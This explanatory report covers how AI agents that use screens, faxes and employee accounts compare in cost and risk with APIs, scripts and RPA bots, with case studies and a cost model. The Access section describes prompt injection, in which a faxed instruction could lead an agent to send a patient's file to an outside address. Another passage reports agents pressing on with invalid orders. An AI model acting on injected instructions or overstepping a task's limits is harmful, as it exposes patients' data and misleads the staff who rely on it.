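# Human-shaped interfaces and the pressure to deploy general AI agents

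## What are human-shaped interfaces, and what are they said to cause?

A human-shaped interface is a way into a system or organisation that was designed for a person, such as a screen, a mailbox, a phone line or a job role. Most office work passes through these interfaces. AI developers now sell models that can use them too, reading the screen and working the mouse and keyboard much as an employee does. According to one argument about where AI is heading, fitting AI into places built for people costs less than rebuilding those places, this saving pushes firms towards general-purpose agents rather than narrow tools, and the risks change as a result.

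### A clinic with a screen and no API

A clinic might use a patient-record program that is twenty years old. Staff look up patients and enter data by clicking and typing in its graphical user interface (GUI), which consists of the windows, tabs, buttons and forms on the screen. The program has no application programming interface (API), a set of defined commands that other programs could use to operate it. Every day, outside specialists fax colonoscopy results to the clinic, and someone has to find the date of the patient's next screening in each fax and type it into the record. The clinic would like to automate this task.

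The clinic could pay for an integration. The vendor, or a contractor with access to the program's database, adds an API, and a second program then sends a command that amounts to "set this patient's follow-up date to March 2029". Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of AI agents, explain that such commands are appealing because each one names an operation and its arguments, so the receiving service can check who is calling, reject a malformed request and keep a log. The contractor might instead add a command-line interface (CLI), which lets a person or a program operate the software by typing text commands, or a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which software offers tools and data to AI models. Somebody has to build any of these, and the clinic may not have the right to modify the vendor's product.

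The clinic could also leave the program unchanged and use robotic process automation (RPA), in which a script repeats a fixed sequence of human actions on a GUI. van der Aalst, Bichler and Heinzl (2018), in *Robotic Process Automation*, call this "outside-in" automation because the old system stays as it is and a software robot replaces the person using it. NYU Langone Health, a large hospital system in New York, handled nearly the same task this way, as Stevens (2025) describes in *Leveraging Machine Learning and Robotic Process Automation*. A fax server receives the report, a machine-learning model trained on about 7,000 documents looks for the follow-up date, and the result goes into a spreadsheet. An RPA bot then opens the record of each patient in the spreadsheet and enters the date, unless one of nine fixed exceptions applies (for example, a clinician has already set a later date by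 hand, or the bot cannot find the patient). In a trial on 690 reports, 265 reached the bot, which updated 188 records correctly, set 74 aside as exceptions and got three wrong. The model was less reliable than the bot, since 130 of the 425 reports the model held back did contain a date.

The newest option is a computer-use agent, an AI model that reads the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard, choosing each step itself. Someone at the clinic types "enter the follow-up dates from today's faxes". The model receives a picture of the screen and responds with a click or some typing, then receives a new picture. This repeats until the model submits its work, gives up or reaches a step limit. Nobody has to map the buttons beforehand. If the vendor moves the date field, a simple script may fail or type into the wrong box, while an agent can look for the field elsewhere on the screen.

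But the agent may not have a written list of nine exceptions either, so it has to work out for itself when to stop. Stanford Medicine's *The $1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can't Yet Solve* (2026) gives an example from the same sort of office. An order requires a record of a face-to-face evaluation, but the one in the chart is more than six months old, so the order is invalid. The agent should stop and document the reason. Many AI systems can read the date correctly but carry on anyway, sometimes even trying to fax the incomplete paperwork.

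### Generality is not autonomy

The NYU bot is a narrow tool, meaning a system built for one task or a small set of tasks, with fixed inputs and actions. A general agent pursues many kinds of goals across many applications and chooses its own steps. Either kind of system can work through APIs or screens. The NYU bot is very narrow but still operates a screen as a human clerk would, and *How Smart Is Your GUI Agent?* (Feng and Chen, 2026) lists a family of scripting products that operate GUIs in this way. A general agent may do most of its work through APIs and typed commands and rarely use a screen.

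A general model can also be deployed narrowly. A clinic could use a model capable of booking appointments, arguing with insurers and reordering gloves, but permit it only to copy dates into one field.

A system's autonomy is how much it does without a person, which is different from its generality, or how many kinds of task it can take on. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats the two as separate dimensions of an agent, along with its power to affect its surroundings and the complexity of its goals. The paper's autonomy scale runs from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight or control.

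The NYU team wanted no human involvement after staff scanned a report, unless the model's confidence was low. Such a tool is quite autonomous, even though it does only one job. An agent that can use every program in the building but needs a nurse to approve each click is very general but barely autonomous.

Generality and autonomy are easy to confuse, and even the published scales mix them to some extent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.1 covers a single automated task and A.2 covers a range of them, which is partly a difference in breadth. At the top level of Feng and Chen's six-level scale for GUI agents, an agent needs no human help and also works across any software. The distinction matters for the argument about interfaces because, if human-shaped interfaces do favour general agents, it does not follow that they favour unsupervised ones. A firm could buy a general agent and still have a person,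 such as a nurse, supervise it.

### The argument as four claims

The argument has four claims, called reach, cost, generality and access here. The first three are meant to explain what would cause firms to choose general agents. Access is about the consequences, and it could be true even if that explanation is wrong, because a narrow bot can also log in under an employee's account.

Much valuable work can be reached only through interfaces made for people. Healthcare paperwork seems to be a strong example. According to PHTI's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026), only 40% of prior-authorisation transactions in American healthcare, in which a provider asks an insurer to approve care in advance, are automated. Most still depend on phone, fax or other manual work. *HealthAdminBench*, a test of computer-use agents on this kind of office work, uses four separate simulated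 systems to represent it: a patient record, two insurers' portals and a fax system. Van der Aalst and colleagues call the people who carry information between such systems the "glue" that holds them together.

These observations show that people do the work through human interfaces today, but not that these interfaces are the only means of access, as the claim states. An office may send a fax out of habit when it could send the document electronically. *MedCUA-Bench* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence, describing clinical software as closed and proprietary, with little access through APIs. However, that description is meant to explain why researchers struggle to build tests on real medical systems, and a hospital that pays for a licence may have access that a researcher lacks.

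Better evidence for the claim would be the share of an industry's tasks, weighted by value, that depend on systems with no usable machine access. The claim would be weaker if most programs had a workable layer beneath the graphical interface (GUI). *CLI-Anything* (2026) argues that they do, because real applications already contain backends, file formats, command systems and APIs. Developers could, it argues, expose these to agents as commands while keeping the GUI for people and as a fallback.

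Law can also move the boundary. The National Law Review reported that American health officials proposed widening the definition of access to electronic health information to cover automation such as RPA and agentic AI. The final rule postponed decisions on information blocking, meaning practices that obstruct such access, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026).

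**Cost.** Adapting the AI is cheaper than rebuilding the system, an argument that predates computer-use agents. Van der Aalst and colleagues describe a typical firm in which 20% of the types of case account for 80% of all cases. An integration pays for itself on those common types. The remaining cases are spread over many types, each too rare to justify a project, so people handle them by hand. RPA made some of these types worth automating, which is why van der Aalst, in *Process Mining and RPA*, calls it "the poor man's workflow management solution." An agent that needs no script might make many more of them worth automating.

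A good test would compare the full cost of the same task done both ways, including the hours staff spend checking and correcting the results. NYU's choice of method is weak evidence. Stevens lists using technology the hospital already owned as a condition of the project, which shows a preference for cheap retrofits but not what the alternative would have cost.

Working through a screen can also lead to more errors. *MedUIGym* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested one AI model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on the same patient records through the screen of a simulated hospital record system and through direct requests such as database queries. Some of the records were real and some synthetic. On 396 tasks with identical instructions, the model's average score was 42.8 by screen and 63.8 by direct request. But on one set of tasks, which includes jobs like looking up a patient's latest magnesium level, it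 did better through the screen, at 80.0% against 53.3%. So a clinic that saves on integration may lose some of the saving to mistakes, and how much will depend on the work. The claim would also weaken if integrations became cheap, which is a real possibility, since AI models that can click through a form can often write the code for an API as well.

**Generality.** The argument is that operating arbitrary human interfaces takes general skills, so general agents win. This combines a claim about the skills required with a claim about which agents win. The first is fairly easy to believe. GUIs differ between devices, elements move, and the meaning of a click often depends on what else is on the screen, as Feng and Chen point out. *CarePilot* (2026), a study of AI agents for hospital software, faults older rule-based automation because it does not carry over from one clinical interface to another.

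The claim that general agents therefore win is about what firms buy, and it needs separate evidence. A firm might well want a model with general skills and still confine it to one job, as in the clinic that lets its agent fill in a single field. The strongest version of the claim is that firms will buy drop-in workers, AI systems meant to fill human jobs with little change to the organisation around them.

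The best evidence would come from comparing different kinds of workplace. If interfaces are the cause, firms should replace narrow tools with general agents faster where work is done through screens and phone lines than where good APIs already exist. If general agents spread equally fast in both, something else is probably driving their adoption, and the older dispute over "tool AI" and "agent AI" offers several possible causes unrelated to screens. Narrow systems that continue to do well on human interfaces, as NYU's bot did, would also count against the claim. The interfaces may also change. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which studies general agents working through the same screens as people, identifies software designed for machines from the outset as an important alternative direction. If software owners adopt that approach, there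 will be less need for agents that can operate human interfaces.

**Access.** An agent that takes a person's place inherits the access and trust given to that person, which changes the risks. If the clinic's agent logs in as the receptionist, it can open every chart the receptionist can, and an insurer who gets a message from that account will assume the receptionist wrote it. A well-designed API key could have limited the agent to one operation on one field. Anyone can also send the clinic a fax, and if a fax includes an instruction to forward a patient's file to an outside address, the agent might do it. This is called prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly follows text placed in the content it reads as an instruction.

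The worry predates language models. Van der Aalst and colleagues warned in 2018 of security and ethical risks when RPA bots impersonate people. Zhu and Cai distinguish what a system is competent to do from what it has authority to do, and observe that a weak model can hold broad credentials. They also note that an API can expose high-impact operations, so the danger is not limited to agents that work through a screen.

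Evidence for the access claim would therefore have to show that agents caused harm by using permissions or trust that the task didn't require, and that narrower access would have prevented it. Evidence against the claim could come from firms that give agents their own accounts with few permissions and find that the difference disappears.

It could also come from the safeguards that organisations already keep for human staff. Yu and colleagues' test penalises failures such as completing a form for the wrong patient and dispensing a drug before a required co-signature. A record program can block the early dispensing whether a person or an agent is using it. The wrong-patient error is much harder to block, because the form looks correct.

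## What did earlier software robots show about automating work through the screen?

Companies were automating work through the screen long before computer-use agents existed, so part of the argument has already been tested. The practice began with mainframe terminals, which displayed text in a fixed grid, often 24 rows of 80 characters. A program on a desktop computer could find a customer's balance by copying the text at a known row and column, and it could send keystrokes back as if a clerk were typing. Programmers called this screen scraping. After graphical interfaces arrived, software testers began using tools that recorded a person's clicks and keystrokes and replayed them on each new version of a program to check that it still worked. Such a recording can also do a clerk's job if someone runs it on real records.

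Commercial RPA drew on both ideas. Blue Prism started in Britain in 2001, Automation Anywhere in California in 2003 and UiPath in Romania in 2005. Blue Prism's marketing chief began calling its product "robotic process automation" in 2012, according to Lacity and Willcocks (2021) in *Becoming Strategic with Intelligent Automation*, an interview about their six years of research. Other firms then relabelled their own tools, and by 2016 more than two dozen companies said they sold RPA.

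### How a bot works and how it breaks

The clinic in the first section has two ways to build a bot that enters follow-up dates. With a desktop tool, a clerk starts recording and enters one patient's date by hand while the tool stores every click and keystroke. The clerk then replaces the recorded patient number and date with references to spreadsheet columns, so the bot can repeat the steps for each row.

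Willcocks, Lacity and Craig (2017) call the alternative enterprise RPA in *Strategic Transformation Lever for Global Business Services?*, a teaching case with a fictional consultant. It may involve no recording. The builder assembles the job from stored components, such as "log in" or "open a patient record", and connects them with if-then rules. Other bots can use the same components, so when the login page changes, someone can repair one component instead of every recording that includes a login.

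A software robot needs a way to locate each button or field it clicks. The crudest method is to store a position, say 640 pixels from the left of the screen and 410 from the top, but this fails when the window moves. A bot can also store a small picture of the button and search the screen for a match. A more reliable method is to ask the operating system or browser for a list of the elements in the window and look for one whose label or internal name fits a stored description. The bot can then find a date field even if it has moved. But if the vendor renames "Follow-up date" to "Next screening", the bot may find no match.

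The bot logs in with a username and password and works down the spreadsheet, waiting at each record for the date field to appear before it types. It puts cases that break one of its rules on a list for a person to handle.

A missing field usually stops the bot, and a slow system can make it time out. These failures are easy to notice. Odd data is a worse problem when the screen looks normal, because the bot carries on. When Telefónica O2, a British mobile operator, first let customers order the iPhone in advance, some excited customers ordered several times. A clerk would probably have guessed that each of them wanted one phone, but the bot sent them several.

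*Robotic Process Automation from the Design-Capital Perspective* (Ruha, Rinta-Kahila and Penttinen, 2023) describes a UiPath bot that Ruha configured as an employee of a Finnish engineering company. To check the contact details on outgoing bills, the bot looked up each customer in a public business register and in the company's customer system, copied both results into a spreadsheet, and ticked a box if they agreed. The register gave a property manager's name while the customer system gave an email address, so the team made a table of about 500 rows linking names to email domains. The finished bot could approve roughly 30% of the bills, and the team saw no wrong approvals in a test of about a thousand. However, nobody could use the computer while the bot was running, because opening another program made it fail.

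Some of the data the bot needed had no API. That is a small but direct piece of evidence for the reach claim.

### Three back offices

The best-known evidence that RPA paid off comes from the London School of Economics, where Mary Lacity, Leslie Willcocks and Andrew Craig published three case studies in 2015. Blue Prism sponsored the research, and Lacity and Willcocks later said they had started with "known successes". The studies also rely heavily on interviews with the companies and the software provider. They are good evidence of what RPA could do in favourable conditions, but not of what an ordinary buyer got.

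| Company | Processes automated | Robots | Transactions a month | Reported financial result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telefónica O2 | 15 | More than 160 | 400,000 to 500,000 | Return of 650 to 800% over three years |
| Xchanging, an outsourcing firm | 14 | 27 | About 70,000, possibly more | Savings of 11 to 30%, depending on the process |
| A large European utility | About 25 | 300 | 1 million | Average return of 200% within a year |

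Lacity, Willcocks and Craig (2015) explain in *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* that a "robot" at O2 is one software licence. O2's robots moved customers' numbers to new SIM cards, ran credit checks and processed orders. A team of three built the automations, which came to handle about 35% of back-office transactions. Calls from customers chasing up requests fell by more than 80% a year because the robots took minutes to finish some jobs that had taken days.

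Xchanging handled paperwork for the London insurance market. *Robotic Process Automation at Xchanging* (Willcocks, Lacity and Craig, 2015) describes a robot, named Poppy by staff, that produced the notes brokers use to submit premiums. Poppy could finish a batch of 500 in around half an hour, a task that had previously taken days. Across the automated processes, 93% of cases were completed without human involvement. The monthly volume is uncertain because the project's leader put it at about 70,000 cases, while the paper's table lists 120,000 followed by two question marks.

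At a utility that asked to stay anonymous, the mainframe rejected meter readings that made no sense, such as one lower than the previous quarter's, and 25 to 30 people corrected them by hand. A software robot then took over the corrections that followed fixed rules and left the rest to staff. *Mature Capabilities in the Energy Sector* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) reports that by 2015, two people in a control room were running 300 robots that did the work of about 600 employees.

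The utility had expected to retire the meter-reading robot because it was installing an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, a large software package that would run much of the business and replace many of the old programs. But the new system also left people with manual steps, so the company brought the robot back to do them. This supports the reach claim better than another old program without an API would, because the company paid to rebuild its systems and still had work that went through a screen.

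### A cheaper way past the IT department

O2 also came close to a proper test of the cost claim, which is to do the same task both ways. Its IT department already owned a business process management system, which developers use to build workflows that connect to the programs behind the screens. In 2010 the back office tried RPA on SIM swaps and on adding credits to customers' accounts, and finished within two weeks. A second team then took three weeks to automate SIM swaps and a similar process with the management system.

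The speeds were similar, but the projected returns were much higher for RPA. Using RPA for ten processes would pay for itself in ten months, while the conventional route would take up to three years. Over three years, O2 expected a net benefit of nearly £1 million from RPA and nothing from the alternative. Lacity and colleagues attributed the difference to the IT staff that the conventional project needed. For RPA, the back office could reassign people from its own process-improvement team without changing its budget. Their time still had value, so the comparison probably overstates RPA's advantage. The figures are also forecasts from a business case, not actual costs.

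O2's IT department asked why the company needed more automation software and thought RPA was screen scraping. Wayne Butterfield, who ran the back office, recalled that IT saw such tools as "unsupported macros created by keyboard warriors in darkened rooms". He had not told IT about the trial. The robot worked so fast that O2's fraud and security team went looking for an intruder, and Butterfield nearly lost his job.

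IT staff elsewhere had similar worries. The utility's IT managers asked how they could guarantee security and response times on systems that another department's robots were using. At Xchanging, some technologists did not want the business side to control what they saw as a large IT change. Some of these objections were about who controlled IT work, but Neil Wright, Blue Prism's director of professional services, agreed that IT architects had been right to hate the old screen scrapers, which failed if anybody touched the screen during a run.

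RPA appealed to managers partly because they could automate work without waiting for the IT department. HfS Research's *Robotic Automation Emerges as a Threat to Traditional Low-Cost Outsourcing*, an early report on Blue Prism by an outsourcing research firm, cites "IT bureaucracy" as the reason companies sent rule-based work abroad instead of automating it. Many of these jobs were too small or too short-lived for IT to take on. A robot needed only a login and the screens staff already used. A human-shaped interface may therefore save a department as much by removing the wait for IT's permission and attention as by avoiding programming. That saving could remain even if APIs became very cheap to write.

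HfS Research also gave the price comparison that helped to sell RPA. An onshore worker cost $80,000, an offshore worker doing the same job cost $30,000, and a Blue Prism robot cost $15,000 or less. By those figures, a robot costs at least 81% less than an onshore worker, but Xchanging saved only 11 to 30% per process. One likely reason is that robots usually took over part of a process and left the rest to people. EY's *Get ready for robots* (2016), a brochure from a consultancy that installs RPA, also points out this limit.

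### Upkeep and stalled programmes

The claim that 30 to 50% of RPA projects fail, which has circulated for years, comes from the same brochure, in which EY said it had seen "as many as 30 to 50% of initial RPA projects fail". The brochure gives no number of projects and no definition of failure, and it advertises EY's help to companies whose first attempt went wrong. EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* (2019) later presented the figure as the finding of "an EY study". Academic papers have repeated it since, sometimes dropping the word "initial". The figure is a consultancy's impression of the cases it saw, so it isn't a reliable failure rate for RPA projects.

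There is better evidence that most companies used few robots, so O2 and the utility were unusual. Deloitte's *The robots are ready. Are you?* reports a September 2017 survey with more than 400 responses, in which only 3% of organisations had 50 or more robots. Respondents said the IT organisation was the least supportive group. Those who had implemented RPA were mostly pleased with its accuracy and said it paid for itself in about a year, but 63% said it took longer to set up than they expected (only 32 people answered that question). Deloitte predicted near-universal adoption within five years. By the end of 2019, according to Lacity and Willcocks, only 13% of organisations had scaled up their RPA, and a year later very few customers had more than 100 robots.

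Doolin, Techatassanasoontorn and colleagues (2025), in *Theorising Robotic Process Automation as Socio-Technical Change*, show how an automation programme can stall. They followed a university's first bot from late 2019 to late 2022 and interviewed the managers, developers and admissions staff who dealt with it. The bot handled applications from domestic school leavers. It ran a report to find these applications in the student management system, made a series of checks, including one in an external university entrance system, and produced a provisional offer letter. The admissions manager expected it to process thousands of applications without staff involvement.

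The student system was poorly suited to automation. Some of its controls were hidden from the bot, so the university had the system changed to suit it. For other steps, the developer had the bot read the database directly instead of using the screen, which was faster. Both fixes depart from the usual description of RPA as a layer that leaves the underlying systems alone. They also complicate the reach claim, since the screen was used partly for convenience and the bot took a more direct route where one was available.

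After the launch, new releases of the student system sometimes removed or changed an element the bot looked for. Staff then went back to processing applications by hand until the developer had fixed the bot. The project team wanted to test the bot against each release earlier, but that required a third software licence, which the university couldn't afford. During busy hours the system slowed down so much that a member of staff would have been quicker, according to the admissions manager. The bot also sent staff some applications that it should have handled itself, and they learned to correct these and leave them for its next run.

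The bot saved less time than the university had hoped. Staff still liked it, and several described it as a colleague who took away the dull work. The university considered two more processes but decided that neither came up often enough to justify the development time. The programme then stalled because the university lacked IT staff and capital funding, and its priorities had changed.

This is one bot at an institution with little money, and a richer organisation might have bought the extra licence. But its problem with new releases was common. The utility also had to reconfigure robots when a program gained new menu items or buttons, and Ruha and colleagues expected the same trouble if the public register changed its pages. Even UiPath says many companies underestimate the work that remains after the first automation is running. The cost claim still holds where robots paid off, but the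 cost of a retrofit has to include years of repairs, which early business cases probably left out or guessed.

### The work that scripts could not take

RPA fits poorly with the generality claim. Its bots are scripts with no general skills, yet they have operated human interfaces commercially for about two decades. At O2 and the utility, they handled between a fifth and about a third of back-office work.

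They could do this because companies gave them very regular work. The utility looked for processes with unambiguous rules, few exceptions, predictable volumes and screens that seldom changed. Xchanging rejected several processes before it found four to start with. Even with Poppy, people first had to put the brokers' untidy files into a standard template. Staff were adapting the work to the robot, and counting only the robot's transactions leaves out that effort.

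A process had to be large as well as regular to be automated. O2 automated a process only if doing so would save the work of at least three full-time employees. Many of its processes took less than half of one person's time, and Butterfield expected people to keep doing those permanently.

Some of the remaining work needs only a little judgement about messy inputs, which a narrow tool can supply without a general agent. Lacity and Willcocks describe how IBM automated the sorting of customers' support emails in 2017. A robot logged in and fetched each email, a machine-learning model trained on thousands of old requests classified the problem, and the robot sent the email to the right team. When the model's confidence was low, a person decided. The NYU system has much the same design.

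The case for general agents is stronger for rare tasks. A job that comes up twice a month may not justify the cost of writing a script or collecting thousands of examples to train a model, and a general agent needs neither. This advantage would shrink if newer record-and-replay tools made scripts much cheaper to produce, as they are meant to.

In 2026 the RPA vendors Blue Prism, Automation Anywhere and UiPath all sell AI agents alongside scripted bots. UiPath's platform, for example, can assign an agent the parts of a process that require interpretation and leave the fixed steps to a bot. The vendors have a large base of existing bots to protect, so their product lists are weak evidence of what customers need. Still, a customer whose script already processes thousands of identical cases correctly has little reason to pay for a model to choose each click.

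## When is it cheaper to give AI the human's interface than to build a new one?

A computer-use agent saves a firm the cost of writing a script, but each run costs more because an AI model has to read every screen and some runs go wrong. Which is cheaper therefore depends mostly on how often the task comes up.

### A cost model for one task

Take the clinic's follow-up dates again, and let one run mean entering one patient's date. Each way of automating the task has a fixed cost F, which the clinic pays however many faxes arrive, and a cost per run. Over n runs:

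total cost = F + n × cost per run

For an API or a script, the cost per run is mostly computing and is close to zero. For an agent it has two parts:

cost per run = s + e × L

Here, s is the price of the AI model's work on one run, e is the share of runs that go wrong, and L is the average cost of a run that goes wrong, including the time someone spends finding and fixing the mistake. The figures below are illustrative, and the fixed costs include upkeep over the life of the task.

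| Option | F | Cost per run | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs | 2 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | $60,000 | $0.02 | $60,020 | $60,200 | $62,000 | $100,000 |
| Script | $15,000 | $0.05 | $15,050 | $15,500 | $20,000 | $115,000 |
| Agent | $4,000 | $1.00 | $5,000 | $14,000 | $104,000 | $2,004,000 |

Each agent run costs an average of $1, with 40 cents going to the AI model and 60 cents to mistakes, which occur in 2% of runs and cost $30 each. The script becomes cheaper than the agent after about 11,600 runs, which is the $11,000 difference in their fixed costs divided by the $0.95 difference in their costs per run. The script then stays cheapest up to 1.5 million runs, and the API is cheapest beyond that.

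A clinic that gets five of these faxes a working day would take about nine years to receive 11,600, so it should use the agent. A hospital that gets a hundred a day would pass that number in under six months, so it should pay for a script.

### What moves the break-even point

Mistakes account for more of the agent's cost than the AI model does. If the error rate e falls from 2% to 0.5%, a run costs 55 cents and the agent is cheapest up to 22,000 runs. If the AI model became free but the error rate stayed at 2%, the agent would be cheapest up to 20,000 runs. The cost of a mistake matters as much as the error rate. A wrong date for a cancer screening could easily cost more than $30 to put right, and at $300 the script becomes cheaper than the agent after about 1,700 runs.

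The clinic could have a clerk check every run. A minute of checking by someone paid $30 an hour costs 50 cents. If mistakes cost an average of 60 cents a run, checking saves only 10 cents a run even if the clerk catches all of them. If they cost $6 a run, checking is clearly worthwhile. So where errors are expensive, the cheapest arrangement may be a general agent with little autonomy, whose work a person reviews.

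Cheaper programming narrows the range of runs over which the computer-use agent is the cheapest option. If AI coding agents cut the API's fixed cost to $10,000, the API would be cheaper than the script both to build and to run, and the computer-use agent would be cheapest only below about 6,100 runs. If the API's fixed cost stayed above roughly $15,000, that range would not change, because the script would still be the first alternative to become cheaper than the computer-use agent as runs increased. Coding agents can also write scripts, and a script that cost $6,000 to build would become cheaper than the computer-use agent after about 2,100 runs.

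It is unclear how far coding agents can lower these fixed costs, because programming is only part of an integration. Someone also has to get the vendor's permission, pass a security review and find out what each database field means. If this work accounts for half of the $60,000, the API will cost at least $30,000 however good coding agents become.

Another way to lower the fixed cost is to share it. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) proposes a marketplace where agents pay for routes into websites that other agents have already worked out. As in the similar calculation above, an agent buys a route only if the search fee, the installation fee and the cost of n uses total less than the cost of working out the site again through a browser. This could help with a popular website, but it would do little for a twenty-year-old record program that runs only on a clinic's own computers.

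### What agents cost in 2026

The closest real test of this trade-off comes from Volvo, which uses AI agents to test the touchscreens in its vehicles. An agent needs a harness, the software that passes the screen to the AI model and carries out the actions it chooses. *Build or Adopt?* (Khoee, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares the harness Volvo built with two general-purpose ones, Claude Code and OpenCode. All three had the same tools for operating the screen. On 66 of Volvo's tests, such as switching an air vent on and off, Volvo's harness cost $0.13 a task with the AI model it normally uses, while the general harnesses cost between $0.92 and $4.97. Long form-filling tasks on Booking.com cost as much as $13.49.

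If each agent run in the clinic example cost $4.97 instead of 40 cents, the script would become cheaper overall after about 2,000 runs, or after about 800 if each run cost $13.49. The 40-cent figure therefore applies to a short task on an efficient system.

The Volvo study shows a firm trading a fixed cost for a running cost, though it does not compare agents with APIs, because all of Volvo's harnesses work through the screen. The general harnesses cut the engineering work from about half of one person's time to a tenth. At 60 tests per working night, the extra AI bills were equivalent to the cost of 0.06 to 0.39 of an engineer, so the total cost was 3 to 66% lower. By the same figures, the most expensive general option would stop saving money at about 62 tests a night, and the cheapest at a little under 400. As in the clinic, the option with the low fixed cost is cheaper at low volumes.

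But those totals leave out the cost of mistakes. Every system passed only 55 to 61% of the runs, and Volvo's testers often examine failures by hand. The general harnesses would add to that work because they gave inconsistent results on three to six of the 66 tasks, compared with one or two for Volvo's own. The engineering figures are also estimates, and testers had not yet started using the general version.

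Low fixed costs also leave the buyer with less to lose if circumstances change. Volvo built its harness when no capable general product existed. The harness still works, but Khoee and colleagues found that as outside products improved, the team struggled to justify maintaining its own. A clinic that writes a script could similarly lose its investment if the vendor replaces the record program a year later.

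Teaching an agent a new program can be cheap. In *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026), training an agent on an unfamiliar application took an average of 47 hours on three high-end processors, plus about $38 in fees for other AI models. At an illustrative $3 per processor-hour, the total is less than $500. Most of the clinic's $4,000 would probably go to accounts, security checks and trial runs.

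The running cost depends on how much the AI model has to read. Volvo's harness gives the model a short record of earlier steps, while the general ones resend a growing history that includes descriptions of earlier screens. If each step adds the same amount of text and the harness trims nothing, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading, though in practice harnesses do trim. Reading screens is also expensive. In all but one of the task categories in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), agents using a web browser consumed 1.5 to 20.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, as agents typing commands.

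A low price per run can also mislead. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the fewest steps of any agent on *HealthAdminBench*, partly because it tended to stop before finishing when it had difficulty. A firm therefore needs to know the cost per finished task, including the cost of failed attempts.

Longer tasks may change the cost comparison, which matters for drop-in workers because whole jobs include long tasks. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025) uses data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. At their most economical, agents doing software work cost between $0.40 and $40 for each hour a human engineer would have needed, compared with $120 for the engineer. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Ord took such figures as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising as agents take on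 longer work.

The method probably overstates those costs because it divides a spending cap by the length of task that an agent completes half the time, while the cap must also be high enough for the agent's successes on much longer tasks. In METR's records of individual runs, successful attempts near the limit of each AI model's ability cost roughly 3% of what a human would cost, and that share has not risen as the models have improved.

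Mistakes may be the bigger problem. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of ruining the work at each step, and the steps are independent, a 20-step run fails about 2% of the time and a 100-step run about 9.5%. Counting those failures and an AI bill five times as large, the longer run costs about $4.86, and a $15,000 script becomes cheaper than the agent after some 2,300 runs (though a longer script would also cost more to write). Agents can sometimes recover from mistakes, which weakens this effect. In Volvo's study, the general harnesses still completed 78 to 83% of the Google Maps runs in which they made a wrong move, compared with 24 to 53% for Volvo's own.

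### Many small tasks and one agent

The cost argument for a general agent is most convincing when an office has many tasks, as offices usually do. Suppose a clinic group has 50 different tasks, each of which will come up 1,000 times. A clerk who takes six minutes at $30 an hour costs $3 a run, or $150,000 for all the tasks. Fifty scripts would cost about $752,000. Fifty agents, each set up separately for $4,000, would cost $250,000 in total, so leaving the work with the clerks would be cheapest.

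But much of the set-up may be the same for every task. If $3,000 of it is a one-off cost, such as a security review and a logging system, and each task then needs only $1,000 of instructions and testing, the total falls to $103,000, which makes the agent cheaper than the clerks. This result depends on the variety of the work, because if all 50,000 runs were the same task, one script could do them for $17,500.

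Tasks can share an API in the same way. If all 50 tasks use one record program, a single $60,000 API plus $1,000 of programming per task would cost about $111,000, nearly the same as the agent. With a $10,000 API, the total would be $61,000. The general agent's advantage is therefore greatest when the tasks are spread across many programs, as in offices that deal with several insurers' websites and a fax machine.

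The group could still limit the agent's access by running the same AI model under 50 restricted accounts, which would add a little to the set-up cost.

Narrow tools can also spread their fixed costs by serving many firms. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, which summarises a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, uses "minimum viable scale" for the point at which an AI system becomes as cheap as the workers it would replace. Its example is a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000, who spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A vision system could save at most about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost. Across 414 vision tasks, the study found that automation was worthwhile for only 23% of the wages if each firm paid for its own system, but for as much as 88% if providers sold systems across whole industries at competitive prices.

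These estimates are for custom vision systems, so the percentages do not carry over to agents that use a screen, but the effect of sharing one system among many customers does. A company could sell every clinic in the country the same tool for entering follow-up dates, and because the task is so common, the tool would probably cost less than a general agent. The case for general agents is stronger for tasks that only one office has, or that every office does differently.

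Investors are less selective about where agents fit. *Computer use agents*, an article by Rastogi, Zec and Bodiu from Citigroup's venture capital arm, suggests using agents for processes too varied or too rare for RPA. This agrees with the cost model. But the article also names high-volume, repetitive work, such as processing credit card applications, as the most immediate opportunity. An agent makes sense there only if the volume is spread across many small variations of the task.

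### The price of replacing an old system

The $60,000 in the example pays for a new interface to an old program. Replacing the program can cost far more. The US government spends over $100 billion a year on information technology, and agencies typically report that about 80% goes on running and maintaining existing systems, according to *Information Technology* (2025), a report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The 11 systems GAO considered most in need of modernisation were between 23 and 60 years old. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising three of the ten systems it had listed in 2019.

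Legis1, citing another GAO review, reports that a federal fund for such work had put roughly $1.03 billion into 68 projects by 2025, or about $15 million each, with modest financial returns so far. Homeland Security has a $1.6 billion project to modernise its financial systems, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. GAO's *DOD Efforts to Buy and Maintain IT Systems Are Billions Over Budget* (2025) describes several Pentagon modernisation projects that have had large cost increases and are running at least a year late.

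A bank that wants to automate one task does not have to replace its core system, so the fair comparison for an agent is with an API or a script. An agent does look cheap next to these sums, and Rastogi and colleagues promote it to banks as "modernization without migration", but replacement also solves problems that an agent leaves in place. Seven of the 11 federal systems have known security weaknesses, and both of the Treasury's depend on programming languages that fewer and fewer people know. If an owner keeps such a system because an agent makes it more convenient, the owner goes on paying for those problems.

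### Electric motors in steam-powered factories

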